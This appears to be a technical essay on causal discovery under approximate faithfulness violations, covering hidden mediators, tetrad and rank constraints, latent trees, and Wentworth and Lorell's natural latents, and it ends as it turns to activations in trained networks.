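A coincidence in one population may not recur in another. Chang and Taskin combine data sets whose graphs may differ but which share a causal order. They score each order on every data set and add the scores. A false order that gives a sparse graph in one population often needs extra arrows in the others.

For example, suppose population 1 has the near-cancelling triangle, while populations 2 and 3 have no direct effect of X₁ on X₃, so their graph is the chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃. The table gives the number of arrows each order needs if the tests miss only the correlation of 0.009.

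| Order | Population 1 | Population 2 | Population 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁, X₂, X₃ (true) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| X₁, X₃, X₂ (false) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |

The false order wins with population 1 alone, the orders tie with the first two populations, and the true order wins once the third is added. But if the other populations also had all three arrows, with every dependence detectable, both orders would need three arrows in each of them. The false order would then keep its advantage however many such populations the investigator added.

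Chang and Taskin report that combining data sets was robust in simulations that violated faithfulness, although their theorems assume that faithfulness holds in every population. Their main simulations used 1,000 observations per data set and 50 repetitions per setting. With ten variables, the average number of wrong entries in the estimated graph fell from 2.22 with one data set to 0.38 with 20. Much of this gain comes from learning edge directions that a single data set cannot determine even under faithfulness. The method also depends on the shared order. When the orders differed substantially, with an average rank correlation of 0.5 or less, analysing each data set separately was more accurate.

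### Near-violations that no method can overcome

Whether an observational method can overcome a near-violation depends on which other graphs can produce nearly the same distribution as the true graph. In the three-variable cancellation, the collider X₁ → X₂ ← X₃ can produce almost the same distribution as the true triangle. The divergence between them is about 0.00004 nats per observation, or 0.04 nats for 1,000 observations. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any result then differs by at most about 0.14 between the two graphs. A method that reports the collider in 95% of samples of this size from the collider must therefore also report it in at least 80% of such samples from the triangle.

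A method that uses the same data can avoid this error only by returning no answer or by excluding one of the two graphs in advance, as k-triangle-faithfulness does. In the loop of four variables, a false graph can also fit the data, but it needs five arrows, while the true graph has four. A method that prefers fewer arrows therefore chooses the true graph in the loop but the false one in the triangle.

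Assumptions about the noise can also exclude a graph. In the cancellation example, all three noise terms have variance 1. In the false collider, X₁ and X₃ have no causes, so their noise variances would have to be 1 and 1.25 to produce the same data. An investigator who knew the noise variances were equal could use this difference to reject the collider with 1,000 observations. But Chang and Taskin warn that such assumptions are generally untestable and can lead to spurious conclusions if false.

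## Can a hidden mediator be recovered from approximate independencies?

Most of the methods so far assume that the investigator has measured every common cause. If she hasn't, two measured variables may be independent given a hidden variable L, but she can't test this without the values of L. She has to infer L from independencies among the measured variables or from equations that their correlations satisfy. Each approach needs its own version of faithfulness, which can nearly fail.

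### Independencies among the measured variables

Suppose rain, L, increases both umbrella sales, X, and road accidents, Y, but nobody has recorded the rain. The price of umbrellas, A, affects only sales, and the number of speed cameras, B, affects only accidents. The graph is A → X ← L → Y ← B. X and Y are dependent whichever measured variables we condition on, but A is independent of Y, and B is independent of X. If sales caused accidents, A would be correlated with Y, and if accidents caused sales, B would be correlated with X. Since neither correlation exists, X and Y must share a hidden cause.

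FCI, an extension of PC that allows for hidden common causes, uses this reasoning and returns the edge X ↔ Y. It requires faithfulness only among the measured variables, and Zhang and Spirtes showed that it is uniformly consistent if λ-strong-faithfulness holds.

A near-violation can make FCI report a hidden cause that doesn't exist. Suppose the true graph is A → X → Y ← B, with no hidden variables and a correlation of 0.2 along each arrow. As in the earlier chain with coefficients of 0.2, a test with 1,000 observations misses the correlation of 0.04 between A and Y about three times in four. When it does, the independencies match those of the umbrella example, so FCI replaces X → Y with X ↔ Y. *Efficient Latent Variable Causal Discovery* (2025) proposes a variant of FCI that runs far fewer tests, which reduces the opportunities for error but doesn't make a correlation of 0.04 easier to detect.

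Even when FCI's output is correct, it reveals little about L. *Hessian Rank Constraint for Learning Structure of Nonlinear Latent Variable Models* (2026) notes that methods of this kind mainly describe relations among the measured variables and do not, in general, identify the hidden ones. The method in *Provable Guarantees and Efficient Learning of Structural Equation Models with Latent Confounders* (Yu and Honorio, 2026) has the same limitation. It separates the combined influence of a few hidden variables from the direct dependencies, and it recovers the graph of the measured variables from a sample of order max(s log p, rp), where p is the number of measured variables, r the number of hidden ones and s the number of edges.

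Often there are no independencies among the observed variables to use. If four survey questions all measure anxiety, every pair of answers is dependent, even given the other answers.

### Tetrads and rank constraints

Four such indicators do leave a trace in the sizes of their correlations. Suppose each is a linear function of one hidden factor L plus independent noise, and let λᵢ be the correlation of Xᵢ with L, known as its loading. The correlation between two indicators is then ρᵢⱼ = λᵢλⱼ, so

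ρ₁₂ρ₃₄ = ρ₁₃ρ₂₄ = ρ₁₄ρ₂₃ = λ₁λ₂λ₃λ₄.

These are tetrad constraints, and the difference between two of the products is a tetrad difference. They generalize to constraints on the rank of a matrix, which is the number of linearly independent rows. For example, the correlations of X₁ and X₄ with X₂ and X₃ form a two-by-two matrix with determinant ρ₁₂ρ₃₄ − ρ₁₃ρ₂₄. When this is zero, one row is a multiple of the other, so the rank is at most 1.

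*Calculation of Entailed Rank Constraints in Partially Non-Linear and Cyclic Models* (Spirtes, 2013) states the Trek Separation Theorem of Sullivant and colleagues, which connects rank to the graph. The covariance matrix between two groups of variables has rank at most r for every choice of coefficients if and only if r variables are enough to intercept every path that contributes to the covariances, with each variable assigned to either the backward or the forward half of the paths. Spirtes extended one direction of the theorem to models in which the hidden variables affect one another nonlinearly or in cycles, as long as the relations from the intercepting variables to the indicators are linear and acyclic.

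Inferring a graph from ranks requires assuming rank-faithfulness, which means that the graph entails, for all coefficients, every rank constraint that holds in the distribution. *Latent Hierarchical Causal Structure Discovery with Rank Constraints* (2022) proves that under this assumption, for the class of graphs it considers, the rank equals the size of the smallest set of hidden variables that d-separates the two groups. *A Versatile Causal Discovery Framework to Allow Causally-Related Hidden Variables* (2023) uses rank to decide whether any hidden variable exists. If none does, the ranks should agree with the skeleton that the independence tests produce, so a disagreement implies at least one hidden variable.

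Ordinary faithfulness among the measured variables does not imply rank-faithfulness. Suppose X₁ and X₂ measure one factor, X₃ and X₄ measure another, all four loadings are 0.7, and the factors correlate at 0.95. Then ρ₁₂ and ρ₃₄ are 0.49, and the other four correlations are 0.4655. If a third hidden variable raises X₁ and lowers X₂, reducing ρ₁₂ to 0.4422, the products ρ₁₂ρ₃₄, ρ₁₃ρ₂₄ and ρ₁₄ρ₂₃ are all 0.2167, as if there were a single factor. No independence holds among the indicators, so ordinary faithfulness is satisfied, but rank-faithfulness fails.

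Spirtes defends rank-faithfulness with the usual argument that violations of it have measure zero, but he notes that determinants very close to zero can still mislead an algorithm that tests ranks.

### Two factors that look like one

The two-factor model is already a near-violation without the third hidden variable. Its tetrad difference is

ρ₁₂ρ₃₄ − ρ₁₃ρ₂₄ = 0.2401 − 0.2167 = 0.0234.

An algorithm that treats tetrad differences below 0.03 as zero will therefore report one factor, however large the sample.

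*Latent Hierarchical Causal Structure Discovery with Rank Constraints* tests rank using canonical correlations. The first canonical correlation between two groups of variables is the largest correlation that any weighted sum of one group has with any weighted sum of the other. The second is the largest among sums uncorrelated with the first ones, and so on. The rank is the number that are not zero. (The paper prints the test statistic as a sum over all the canonical correlations, but to test for a rank of at most r, it should leave out the first r.)

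In the example, the first canonical correlation is between X₁ + X₄ and X₂ + X₃, and it is 0.65. The second is between the differences X₁ − X₄ and X₂ − X₃. With one factor and equal loadings, subtraction would remove the factor and leave only independent noise. With two factors, it leaves a small multiple of the difference between them, and the correlation is

(0.49 − 0.4655) / (1 − 0.4655) = 0.046.

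Detecting this at the 5% level in 80% of samples takes about 3,700 observations, by the earlier formula, 7.85/ρ². With 1,000 observations, the test misses the second factor about 70% of the time.

The table repeats the calculation for other correlations between the factors and for weaker indicators.

| Correlation of the factors | Tetrad difference, loadings 0.7 | Observations, loadings 0.7 | Observations, loadings 0.4 |
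|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.086 | 300 | 5,800 |
| 0.9 | 0.046 | 1,000 | 22,000 |
| 0.95 | 0.023 | 3,700 | 88,000 |
| 0.99 | 0.0048 | 87,000 | 2.2 million |
| 0.999 | 0.00048 | 8.5 million | 220 million |

A better test would help only a little. The divergence between the two-factor model and a one-factor model in which all six correlations are 0.474 is only 0.0014 nats per observation. A likelihood-ratio test, which uses all six correlations together, would still need about 2,800 observations. By Pinsker's inequality, with 100 observations the probability of any result differs by at most 0.27 between the two models. Measuring more indicators would help more. With a third indicator of each factor, also with a loading of 0.7, the test would need only about 1,050 observations.

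### What happens in simulations

Spirtes tested how much near-violations affect BuildPureClusters, an algorithm by Silva and colleagues that uses tetrads to sort indicators into clusters that each share one hidden cause. The simulated models had five factors with five indicators each, plus a few extra arrows that made some indicators unsuitable for these clusters. To avoid near-violations that an investigator could notice, he discarded data sets with a correlation between indicators below 0.09 or above 0.9. This filter would keep the two-factor example, in which every correlation is between 0.46 and 0.49.

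With linear relations, the algorithm found an average of 3.9 of the five clusters from 100 observations and 4.8 from 1,000. Nonlinear relations among the factors made no systematic difference, but slightly nonlinear relations between the factors and their indicators affected the results, which got worse with more data. With the stronger of two such distortions and linear relations among the factors, the algorithm found an average of 2.65 clusters from 100 observations and 0.72 from 1,000. Spirtes suggests that the tests rejected the tetrad constraints because the larger samples revealed small departures from them. A test of exact constraints can thus accept an approximate mediator in a small sample and reject it in a large one, even though the approximation is equally good in both.

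### Latent trees

Choi, Tan and colleagues (2010), in *Learning Latent Tree Graphical Models*, give a guarantee for finite samples by restricting both the graph and the correlations. The graph must be a tree, some of whose variables are hidden. For Gaussian variables they define the distance between i and j as

dᵢⱼ = −ln |ρᵢⱼ|.

In a tree, correlations multiply along a path, so the distances add up. Their first algorithm, recursive grouping, uses this to find variables with the same parent:

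1. For each pair i and j, compute dᵢₖ − dⱼₖ for every other measured variable k.
2. If the result is the same for every k, and smaller than dᵢⱼ in absolute value, i and j are siblings. If it always equals dᵢⱼ, then j is the parent of i.
3. Give each group of siblings without a measured parent a new hidden parent, and calculate its distances to the other variables.
4. Repeat with the parents in place of their children until the tree is complete.

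With estimated distances, the results in the second step are never exactly equal, so the algorithm accepts i and j as siblings if the results vary by less than a threshold ε. In the two-factor example, X₁ and X₃ are not siblings. The difference between their distances to k is −0.051 when k is X₂ and +0.051 when k is X₄, a spread of 0.103. If ε is larger than 0.103, the algorithm groups all four indicators under one hidden variable. The spread equals ln(ρ₁₂ρ₃₄/ρ₁₄ρ₂₃), so recursive grouping in effect checks a tetrad.

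Choi and colleagues require every edge to have a distance between two positive constants, l and u. Its correlation is then at least e^(−u) and at most e^(−l) in absolute value, which excludes both near-independence and near-copies. If every hidden variable is also within a fixed number of steps of a measured one, the algorithm recovers the tree with probability at least 1 − η when

n > C log(m / ∛η),

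where m is the number of measured variables. The dependence on m is mild, since going from 100 variables to 200 with η = 0.05 increases the required sample by only about 12%.

C is 3 divided by the slowest rate at which the probability of a serious error in a distance comparison falls with n. It depends on l and u, and grows without limit near either end.

- **Correlations near 1.** The errors in the distances must be small compared with the shortest edge. Since they shrink like 1/√n, C grows roughly like 1/l². Raising the largest allowed correlation from 0.95 to 0.99 reduces l from 0.051 to 0.010 and so multiplies C by about 26.
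- **Correlations near 0.** The standard error of an estimated distance is about (1 − ρ²)/(|ρ|√n). Reducing it to 0.05 takes 900 observations when the correlation is 0.5, 39,000 when it is 0.1 and four million when it is 0.01. Choi and colleagues therefore ignore pairs whose estimated distance is above a second threshold, but a hidden variable with only weak links has no closer pairs to use instead.

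Their results on real data show that the number of hidden variables found can depend heavily on the method. On the words in a collection of newsgroup posts, the algorithms that could add several hidden variables found between 26 and 98. Some of these could be clearly interpreted as topics, such as sports or medicine. Recursive grouping found 30 in the full collection but only 8 in a random half of it. A variant that first builds a tree of the measured variables found 51 both times.

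### Hierarchies of hidden variables

Later methods allow richer graphs, but they generally replace explicit bounds on the correlations with conditions on the graph. The 2022 paper on rank constraints lets hidden variables have hidden children and several paths between them. Its algorithm looks for a group of variables whose covariance matrix with all the others has a lower rank than expected, assigns the group that many hidden parents, and repeats the search one level up. To be identified individually, a hidden variable must have at least two children with no other parent, plus two further neighbours. Each factor in the two-factor example has only three neighbours, but a third indicator per factor would be enough to meet this condition. The algorithm is guaranteed to find the correct equivalence class asymptotically, but exact rank-faithfulness still allows factors with a correlation of 0.999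 and very weak loadings. In those cases, the table's sample sizes apply to any test of the same ranks.

*Score-Based Causal Discovery of Latent Variable Causal Models* (2026) scores whole graphs instead. It requires that measured variables have no effects on one another and that one of two further sets of conditions holds. In the first, every hidden variable has at least three measured children, and each measured variable has only one hidden parent. The second allows a hierarchy and several parents but restricts how the hidden variables can be connected. *Towards Identifiability of Hierarchical Temporal Causal Representation Learning* (2025) uses extra time steps instead of extra measured variables. For L layers of hidden variables, it uses 2L + 1 adjacent observations.

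That last result concerns identifiability, or what could be inferred from the exact distribution of the measured variables. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) warns that even when a distribution identifies its graph, it can be too close to one from a competing graph for a real sample to distinguish them.

### Trivial mediators

Every pair of variables has a mediator, so finding one is a weaker result than it sounds. X and Y are independent given X, because Y adds no information about X once X is known, and they are independent given Y for the same reason. Gaussian variables also have a range of exact mediators between these two. If X and Y have a correlation of 0.49, any factor whose loadings multiply to 0.49 is an exact mediator. The loadings could be 0.7 and 0.7, 0.98 and 0.5, or 1 and 0.49, in which case the factor is X itself. When X and Y are weakly correlated,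 two exact mediators can be almost independent of each other, as X and Y are.

In the one-factor model, a third indicator determines the loadings up to sign, because λ₁² must then equal ρ₁₂ρ₁₃/ρ₂₃, and similarly for the other two. This is why Choi and colleagues require each hidden variable to have at least three neighbours. But with only three correlations to determine three loadings, there is usually no way to test the model. Four indicators give six correlations and four loadings, which leaves two equations to test, called the tetrad constraints.

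The constraints also depend on limiting what the hidden variable can be. Choi and colleagues note that a hidden variable with 2^m states can account for any distribution of m yes-or-no variables by recording all their values, which makes them trivially independent given the hidden variable. Natural latents exclude most such copies by also requiring redundancy, which means that the latent can be recovered from each of several parts of the data.

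### Comparing the error with the dependence to be explained

If mediation only has to be approximate, a constant can be another trivial mediator. The mediation error of M can be measured by the conditional mutual information I(X; Y | M), which is zero for an exact mediator. Conditioning on a constant changes nothing, so its error is I(X; Y), the full dependence between X and Y. If X and Y have a correlation of 0.1, this is only 0.005 nats. An investigator who accepts errors up to 0.01 nats would therefore accept a constant, or any variable unrelated to X and Y.

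The error should therefore be compared with a baseline of I(X; Y), which is the error when M is constant. With a correlation of 0.3, the baseline is 0.047 nats, and a mediator with an error of 0.01 accounts for 79% of it. With a correlation of 0.7, the baseline is 0.337 nats and the share is 97%. The error can also exceed the baseline. If X and Y are the two staircase switches and M is the light, the baseline is zero and the error is ln 2. A low ratio of error to baseline rules out constants but not copies of X or Y, which have an error of zero.

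For more than two variables, the corresponding baseline is the total correlation, the divergence between the joint distribution and the product of the marginal distributions. For Gaussian variables it is −½ ln det R, where R is the correlation matrix. In the two-factor example, the total correlation of the four indicators is 0.522 nats. Conditioning on the average of the two factors leaves 0.0016 nats, or 0.3% of the baseline. An algorithm that reports one mediator there gets the number of hidden causes wrong, although a single variable does account for nearly all the dependence. The error matters for predicting the effects of interventions, because raising only the first factor, without affecting the second, would change X₁ and X₂ but not X₃ and X₄, whereas the one-factor model implies that all four move together.

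Measuring the baseline one pair at a time can hide a strong mediator. Suppose 100 indicators of one factor each have a loading of 0.224, so that every pair has a correlation of 0.05. The mutual information for each pair is about 0.00125 nats, so a constant would pass a tolerance of 0.01 nats on every pair. But the total correlation of the 100 indicators is about 1.65 nats, and their average has a correlation of 0.92 with the factor.

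Cui and Xu (2026), in *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions*, study models in which the distribution of the hidden variables is unknown and must be learned along with the parameters. They prove that exact identifiability then fails almost everywhere, because different combinations of parameters and hidden distribution, arbitrarily close to each other, give the same distribution of the measured variables. With many measured variables, however, this ambiguity is small, and consistent estimation can still be possible.

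## What do approximate independencies show about natural latents?

Two people can predict the same data equally well while explaining it with different hidden variables. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one person can be certain that her hidden variable is a function of the other's. Their examples include whether a scientific concept will carry over to a later theory and whether people and AI systems can translate each other's concepts.

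In their setup, Alice and Bob agree on the joint distribution of two observed variables, X₁ and X₂. Alice's model contains a latent variable Λ and Bob's contains Λ′. Bob's latent can be any mediator, which means that X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ′. Alice wants a guarantee that covers every mediator Bob might use. She gets one if Λ also satisfies redundancy, which means that X₁ and X₂ each determine Λ on their own. A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately a natural latent. We can estimate it from either of two separate regions, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing about the particles in one region from those in the other.

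Wentworth and Lorell measure how far a distribution is from fitting a graph by its KL divergence from the product of each variable's probabilities given its parents. For the mediation graph X₁ ← Λ → X₂, this error equals the conditional mutual information I(X₁; X₂ | Λ). For redundancy, they use a graph in which X₁ has two identical copies of Λ as children. The error is then the conditional entropy H(Λ | X₁), the average uncertainty about Λ that remains when we know X₁. It is zero exactly when X₁ determines Λ. The definition requires Λ to be discrete, so a continuous quantity such as temperature has to be rounded.

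### The guarantee and its proof

Suppose Bob's latent has a mediation error of at most ε and Alice's has redundancy errors of at most δ:

I(X₁; X₂ | Λ′) ≤ ε, H(Λ | X₁) ≤ δ, H(Λ | X₂) ≤ δ.

Then

H(Λ | Λ′) ≤ ε + 2δ,

so Bob's latent approximately determines Alice's. Four steps prove this.

1. By the definition of mutual information, H(Λ | Λ′) = I(Λ; X₁ | Λ′) + H(Λ | X₁, Λ′). The last term is at most H(Λ | X₁), because extra knowledge cannot increase average uncertainty, so it is at most δ.
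2. X₁ shares at least as much information with Λ and X₂ together as with Λ alone, so I(Λ; X₁ | Λ′) ≤ I(Λ, X₂; X₁ | Λ′).
3. By the chain rule, the right-hand side equals I(X₂; X₁ | Λ′) + I(Λ; X₁ | X₂, Λ′). The first of these terms is at most ε.
4. The second cannot exceed the uncertainty about Λ given X₂ and Λ′, which is at most H(Λ | X₂), and so at most δ.

Wentworth and Lorell reach the same bound by manipulating graphs. Every step holds for any joint distribution, and they never infer a missing arrow from an independence, so the proof needs the Markov condition but not its converse, faithfulness. They use a graph only as an equation for how a distribution factorises, and they stress that it "does not assert that the factorization is minimal". For instance, X₁, X₂ and Λ satisfy the mediation graph when all three are mutually independent, even though the graph has two arrows.

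The proof needs Λ and Λ′ to have a joint distribution, although they belong to different people's models. Any joint distribution that preserves both models works. For example, we can draw X₁ and X₂, then draw Λ using Alice's probabilities given those values and Λ′ using Bob's.

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the theorem with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and records the median, which is the more common side, then flips it another 1,000 times. The bias is an exact mediator between the two batches. The first batch determines its own median exactly, and the second leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. (One bit is 0.693 nats.) By the theorem, the bias therefore determines the median to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Keeping the two redundancy errors separate in the proof improves the bound to their sum, 0 + 0.058 bits.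 The actual uncertainty about the median given the bias is about 0.041 bits, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair.

The median is not a natural latent, because it leaves about 3 bits of dependence between the batches. The theorem still applies to it, since only Bob's latent has to be a mediator.

*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* leaves open whether a low conditional entropy implies that some function gives the right value with high probability. For discrete variables it does, because the best guess is wrong with probability at most half the conditional entropy in bits. With a conditional entropy of 0.058 bits, someone who knows the bias can guess Carol's median correctly at least 97% of the time.

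The bound is informative only if it is small compared with the entropy of Λ. An event that happens 1.3% of the time has an entropy of about 0.1 bits, so it passes a redundancy tolerance of 0.1 bits even if it has nothing to do with X₁ or X₂.

Redundancy is also necessary for the guarantee. X₁ and X₂ are both trivial mediators, so Bob could use either as his latent, and Alice's latent therefore has to be a function of each. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each latent approximately determines the other.

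The guarantee is less robust to disagreement about the data. *Natural latents are not robust to tiny mixtures* shows that two agents whose predictions are close in KL divergence can still have different natural latents. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are strings of a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the strings are identical, and assigns a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ to the possibility that they are unrelated. Bob reverses these probabilities. The divergence between their predictions is less than 50 bits in either direction, which is tiny compared with the length of the strings. But Alice's natural latent is the whole string and Bob's is a constant, each with errors of about a billionth of a bit. One commenter on the post doubts that agents trained on slightly different data would disagree in this way.

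### A natural latent violates faithfulness

If Λ is an exact natural latent, three conditional independencies hold. X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, by mediation. Λ is independent of X₂ given X₁ because X₁ determines Λ, and it is independent of X₁ given X₂ because X₂ also determines Λ.

In a faithful distribution, two variables that are independent given some set cannot be adjacent. The three independencies therefore rule out all three edges, leaving only the empty graph. That graph implies that the variables are independent without conditioning, but Λ is a function of X₁ and so depends on it unless Λ is constant. So every non-constant exact natural latent is unfaithful to every graph on the three variables. The cause is the same as in the earlier thermometer example, where two variables carry the same information and each makes the other seem irrelevant.

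PC fails here even when every independence test gives the right answer. In the first round it keeps all three edges, because every pair is dependent. In the second round, PC-stable, the order-independent version, deletes all three. The original version deletes two edges and keeps the third, because its endpoints then have no other neighbour to condition on. Which edge remains depends only on the order of the tests. If it is X₁ – X₂, the output shows the latent as unrelated to the data.

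Real natural latents are usually approximate, so they produce near-violations of faithfulness. Suppose Λ is a fair bit, and X₁ and X₂ are copies of it, each flipped independently with probability 0.01. The true graph is X₁ ← Λ → X₂, and the distribution is faithful to it.

| Quantity | Meaning | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| I(X₁; X₂) | dependence between the copies | 0.86 |
| I(X₁; X₂ given Λ) | mediation error | 0 |
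| H(Λ given X₁) | redundancy error | 0.08 |
| I(Λ; X₂ given X₁) | what X₂ adds about Λ | 0.06 |

Suppose an investigator has recorded all three variables in 1,000 cases. Λ and X₁ differ in about ten of them, and X₂ agrees with Λ in nearly all of those. The G² statistic for Λ and X₂ given X₁ is about 82, far above the 5% cut-off of 6, so a significance test detects the dependence. PC then keeps the edges from Λ to both copies, deletes the edge between the copies and returns the correct equivalence class.

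If the investigator instead ignores any conditional mutual information below 0.1 bits, she discards this dependence and, by symmetry, the one between Λ and X₁ given X₂. PC-stable then returns the empty graph, although every pair of variables has at least 0.86 bits of mutual information. Collecting more data would not change the result.

A better natural latent makes the graph harder to infer. If each copy is flipped with probability 0.001, the redundancy error falls to 0.011 bits, which strengthens Alice's guarantee. But in about 37% of samples of size 1,000, Λ and X₁ never differ, so no test on those samples can show that X₂ depends on Λ given X₁.

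### Checking a latent versus inferring a graph

Whether a small dependence matters depends on what the investigator wants to conclude. To check a proposed latent, she only needs upper limits on its errors. An extra 0.01 bits of mediation error weakens the guarantee by 0.01 bits, whatever caused it. But if she is inferring a graph, a dependence just below her threshold can lead her to remove a true edge, and that mistake can lead her to reverse or add other edges.

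She can get the limits she needs from finite samples, without an assumption like strong faithfulness. Suppose Λ and X₁ differ in 10 of 1,000 independent cases. A standard 95% confidence interval puts the true rate of disagreement below about 1.8%. For two yes-or-no variables, this implies that H(Λ | X₁) is at most 0.13 bits. This limit holds for any joint distribution, so it offers the kind of uniform assurance that PC cannot provide under faithfulness alone.

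A test that fails to reject independence does not put an upper limit on the mediation error. With 100 observations, a test at the 5% level misses a correlation of 0.2 about half the time. An investigator checking a mediator should therefore report the largest mediation error consistent with the data, instead of reporting that a test found no significant dependence.

A researcher needs faithfulness with a margin to conclude that an edge is absent, that an arrow points a particular way, or that no further structure exists. Tolerances that are reasonable for checking a latent are too coarse for these conclusions. For Gaussian variables, the earlier formula converts these tolerances into partial correlations, and the last column gives the sample size needed to detect each one at the 5% level with 80% power.

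| Tolerance | Largest partial correlation it ignores | Observations needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 bits (0.069 nats) | 0.36 | 60 |
| 0.01 nats | 0.14 | 400 |
| 0.001 nats | 0.045 | 3,900 |
| 0.00005 nats | 0.01 | 78,000 |

At a tolerance of 0.01 nats, at least 74% of random ten-variable trees have a near-violation. In the thermometer example, the partial correlation of outdoor temperature and drink sales given the thermometer reading amounts to only 0.005 nats. With this tolerance, PC-stable deletes the true edges from temperature to drink sales and to electricity use, however large the sample, and keeps only the edge between temperature and the thermometer.

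The natural latent conditions also don't determine causal direction. Suppose Λ, X₁ and X₂ are three identical copies of one coin toss. Λ might have caused both X₁ and X₂, X₁ might have caused Λ, which then caused X₂, or X₁ might have caused X₂, from which someone then computed Λ. Λ is an exact natural latent in every case, but intervening on it affects both observed variables in the first case and neither in the last. Alice can be sure that Bob's latent determines hers without knowing whether either latent corresponds to a cause.

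### Finding a latent by resampling

The guarantee assumes that Alice already has a candidate. The same two authors proposed a way to construct one when the data have at least three parts. They draw a new value for each part from its distribution given the other parts, and take all the new values together as the latent. If a natural latent exists, the other parts determine it each time, so redrawing a part preserves it and replaces everything else in that part with fresh noise.

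For example, suppose we add X₃, a third noisy copy of the fair bit Λ, also with a 1% error rate. To resample X₁, we look at X₂ and X₃. They agree 98% of the time, and when they do, the new value almost always matches them. When they disagree, the new value is a fair coin toss. Overall, the new value equals Λ about 98% of the time, and its errors are mostly unrelated to those in the old X₁. Resampling requires knowing the joint distribution of the parts, but not observing Λ.

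With only two parts, X₁ and X₂, one can try to improve an existing latent Λ. In *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) draw a new latent from the distribution of Λ given X₁ alone, so X₂ adds no information about the new latent once X₁ is known. They claimed to prove that the error in the other direction, the information X₁ adds about the new latent once X₂ is known, would be at most nine times the larger of the two original errors.

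Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a mistake in the proof and a counterexample to the theorem. The proof shrinks all the errors toward zero and then approximates KL divergence by a squared distance. This approximation is accurate only when the two distributions give nearly equal probabilities to each outcome, and the shrinking doesn't ensure that. For instance, probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 might become 0.002 and 0.001, which still differ by a factor of two. Wentworth and Lorell accepted the correction, and *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) reports that strengthened counterexamples make the error of this step unbounded.

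The result does hold for a different measure of error. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each of two distributions with their average and takes the mean of the two KL divergences. Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, uses the fact that its square root obeys the triangle inequality, which KL divergence does not. If ε₁ and ε₂ are the two original redundancy errors and ε_med is the mediation error, the new latent has one redundancy error of zero, and the other errors are at most

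(2√ε₁ + √ε₂)² for redundancy and (2√ε₁ + √ε_med)² for mediation.

If all three original errors are 0.01, the new ones are at most 0.09.

However, a small Jensen–Shannon error does not give Alice her guarantee, because this divergence cannot exceed 1 bit. Suppose two strings of a million random bits are identical with 99% probability and independent otherwise, and take the first string as the latent. The latent's Jensen–Shannon redundancy error is at most about 0.02 bits, but the second string leaves about 10,000 bits of uncertainty about the latent. Lorell is unsure whether the theory should switch to the new measure.

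The failed theorem was a step toward a larger conjecture about what approximate independencies alone can establish. Λ is a stochastic natural latent if the three conditional independencies above hold approximately. Such a latent need not have low entropy given X₁, because it could include the result of an unrelated coin toss. The conjecture was that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, there is also a function of the data that satisfies mediation and has low entropy given each part.

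A later computer-checked proof confirmed this for two parts with finitely many values. The errors of the best such function add up to at most a fixed multiple of the sum of the stochastic errors. That multiple was 1,771 in the first proof, and later proofs reduced it to below 7. Three approximate independencies can therefore establish that a translatable latent exists, even though PC would infer the wrong graph from them.

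The size of the multiple matters in practice. For the fair bit with two noisy copies, the stochastic errors add up to 0.119 bits, and seven times that is 0.83 bits. A constant would have an error of 0.86 bits, the full dependence between the copies, so the theorem only just guarantees a latent that is not constant. With a multiple of 1,771, the bound would not rule out a constant. The best function has a much smaller error than either bound, since X₁ itself has a total error of only 0.14 bits.

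### Parity and the choice of parts

Parity seems to be a counterexample to the idea that natural latents pick out robust properties like temperature. Suppose a machine stores a row of 100 random bits and repeatedly flips two of them, chosen at random. The parity of the row, meaning whether the number of ones is odd or even, never changes. After many flips, parity is the only thing about the original row that still helps to predict the current one. So it seems to have the same role as the energy of an isolated gas, although it depends on every bit.

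If the parts are the individual bits, parity fails both conditions. It isn't redundant, because any 99 bits give no information about it. It isn't a mediator either, because the bits are independent until we condition on their parity, and then any 99 of them determine the last.

But if X₁ is the whole row at the start and X₂ is the whole row much later, parity is a natural latent. Each row determines the parity, and the two rows are almost independent given the parity. Wentworth and Lorell give a general version, in which a conserved property of a random process is a natural latent between its early and late states. So whether a latent is natural depends on how one divides the data, and their theorem assumes that Alice and Bob have agreed on the division.

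Some divisions have no natural latent. In the staircase example, the two switches and the light are pairwise independent, but any two determine the third. Because the switches are independent, a variable that each switch determines alone must be constant. Conditioning on a constant leaves 1 bit of dependence among the three.

Even between the early and late rows, parity is a natural latent only if the observations are almost perfect. If an observer misreads each bit with probability 0.01, the parity of her 100 readings is correct only about 57% of the time, and the redundancy error rises from zero to 0.99 bits. Slightly misreading 1% of the particles in a gas would hardly change her estimate of its temperature, because the estimate averages over many particles.

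## What changes when the variables are activations in a trained network?

A neural network's activations are the numbers it calculates between input and output. A researcher who records them for many inputs could look for mediators among them or infer a graph, as with any other data. However, as McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Hydra Effect*, her position is almost the opposite of the usual one in causal analysis. She already has the complete graph of the computation, including every weight, and she can set any activation to any value. But she lacks a smaller graph whose variables mean something to her.

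In interpretability, the field that tries to explain how networks produce their outputs, "faithfulness" usually has a different meaning. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) call an interpretation faithful if a simple algorithm accurately describes what happens inside the network. Faithfulness in causal discovery is instead a relation between a distribution and a graph. An explanation can therefore be accurate even if the activations have many independencies that no d-separation accounts for.

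### Activations have no noise of their own

In the linear Gaussian models, every variable has its own noise. An activation normally has none, because the network always computes the same value for the same input. The theorem that unfaithful parameters have measure zero assumes that the noise variances are positive, so it doesn't apply to activations whose noise variances are exactly zero.

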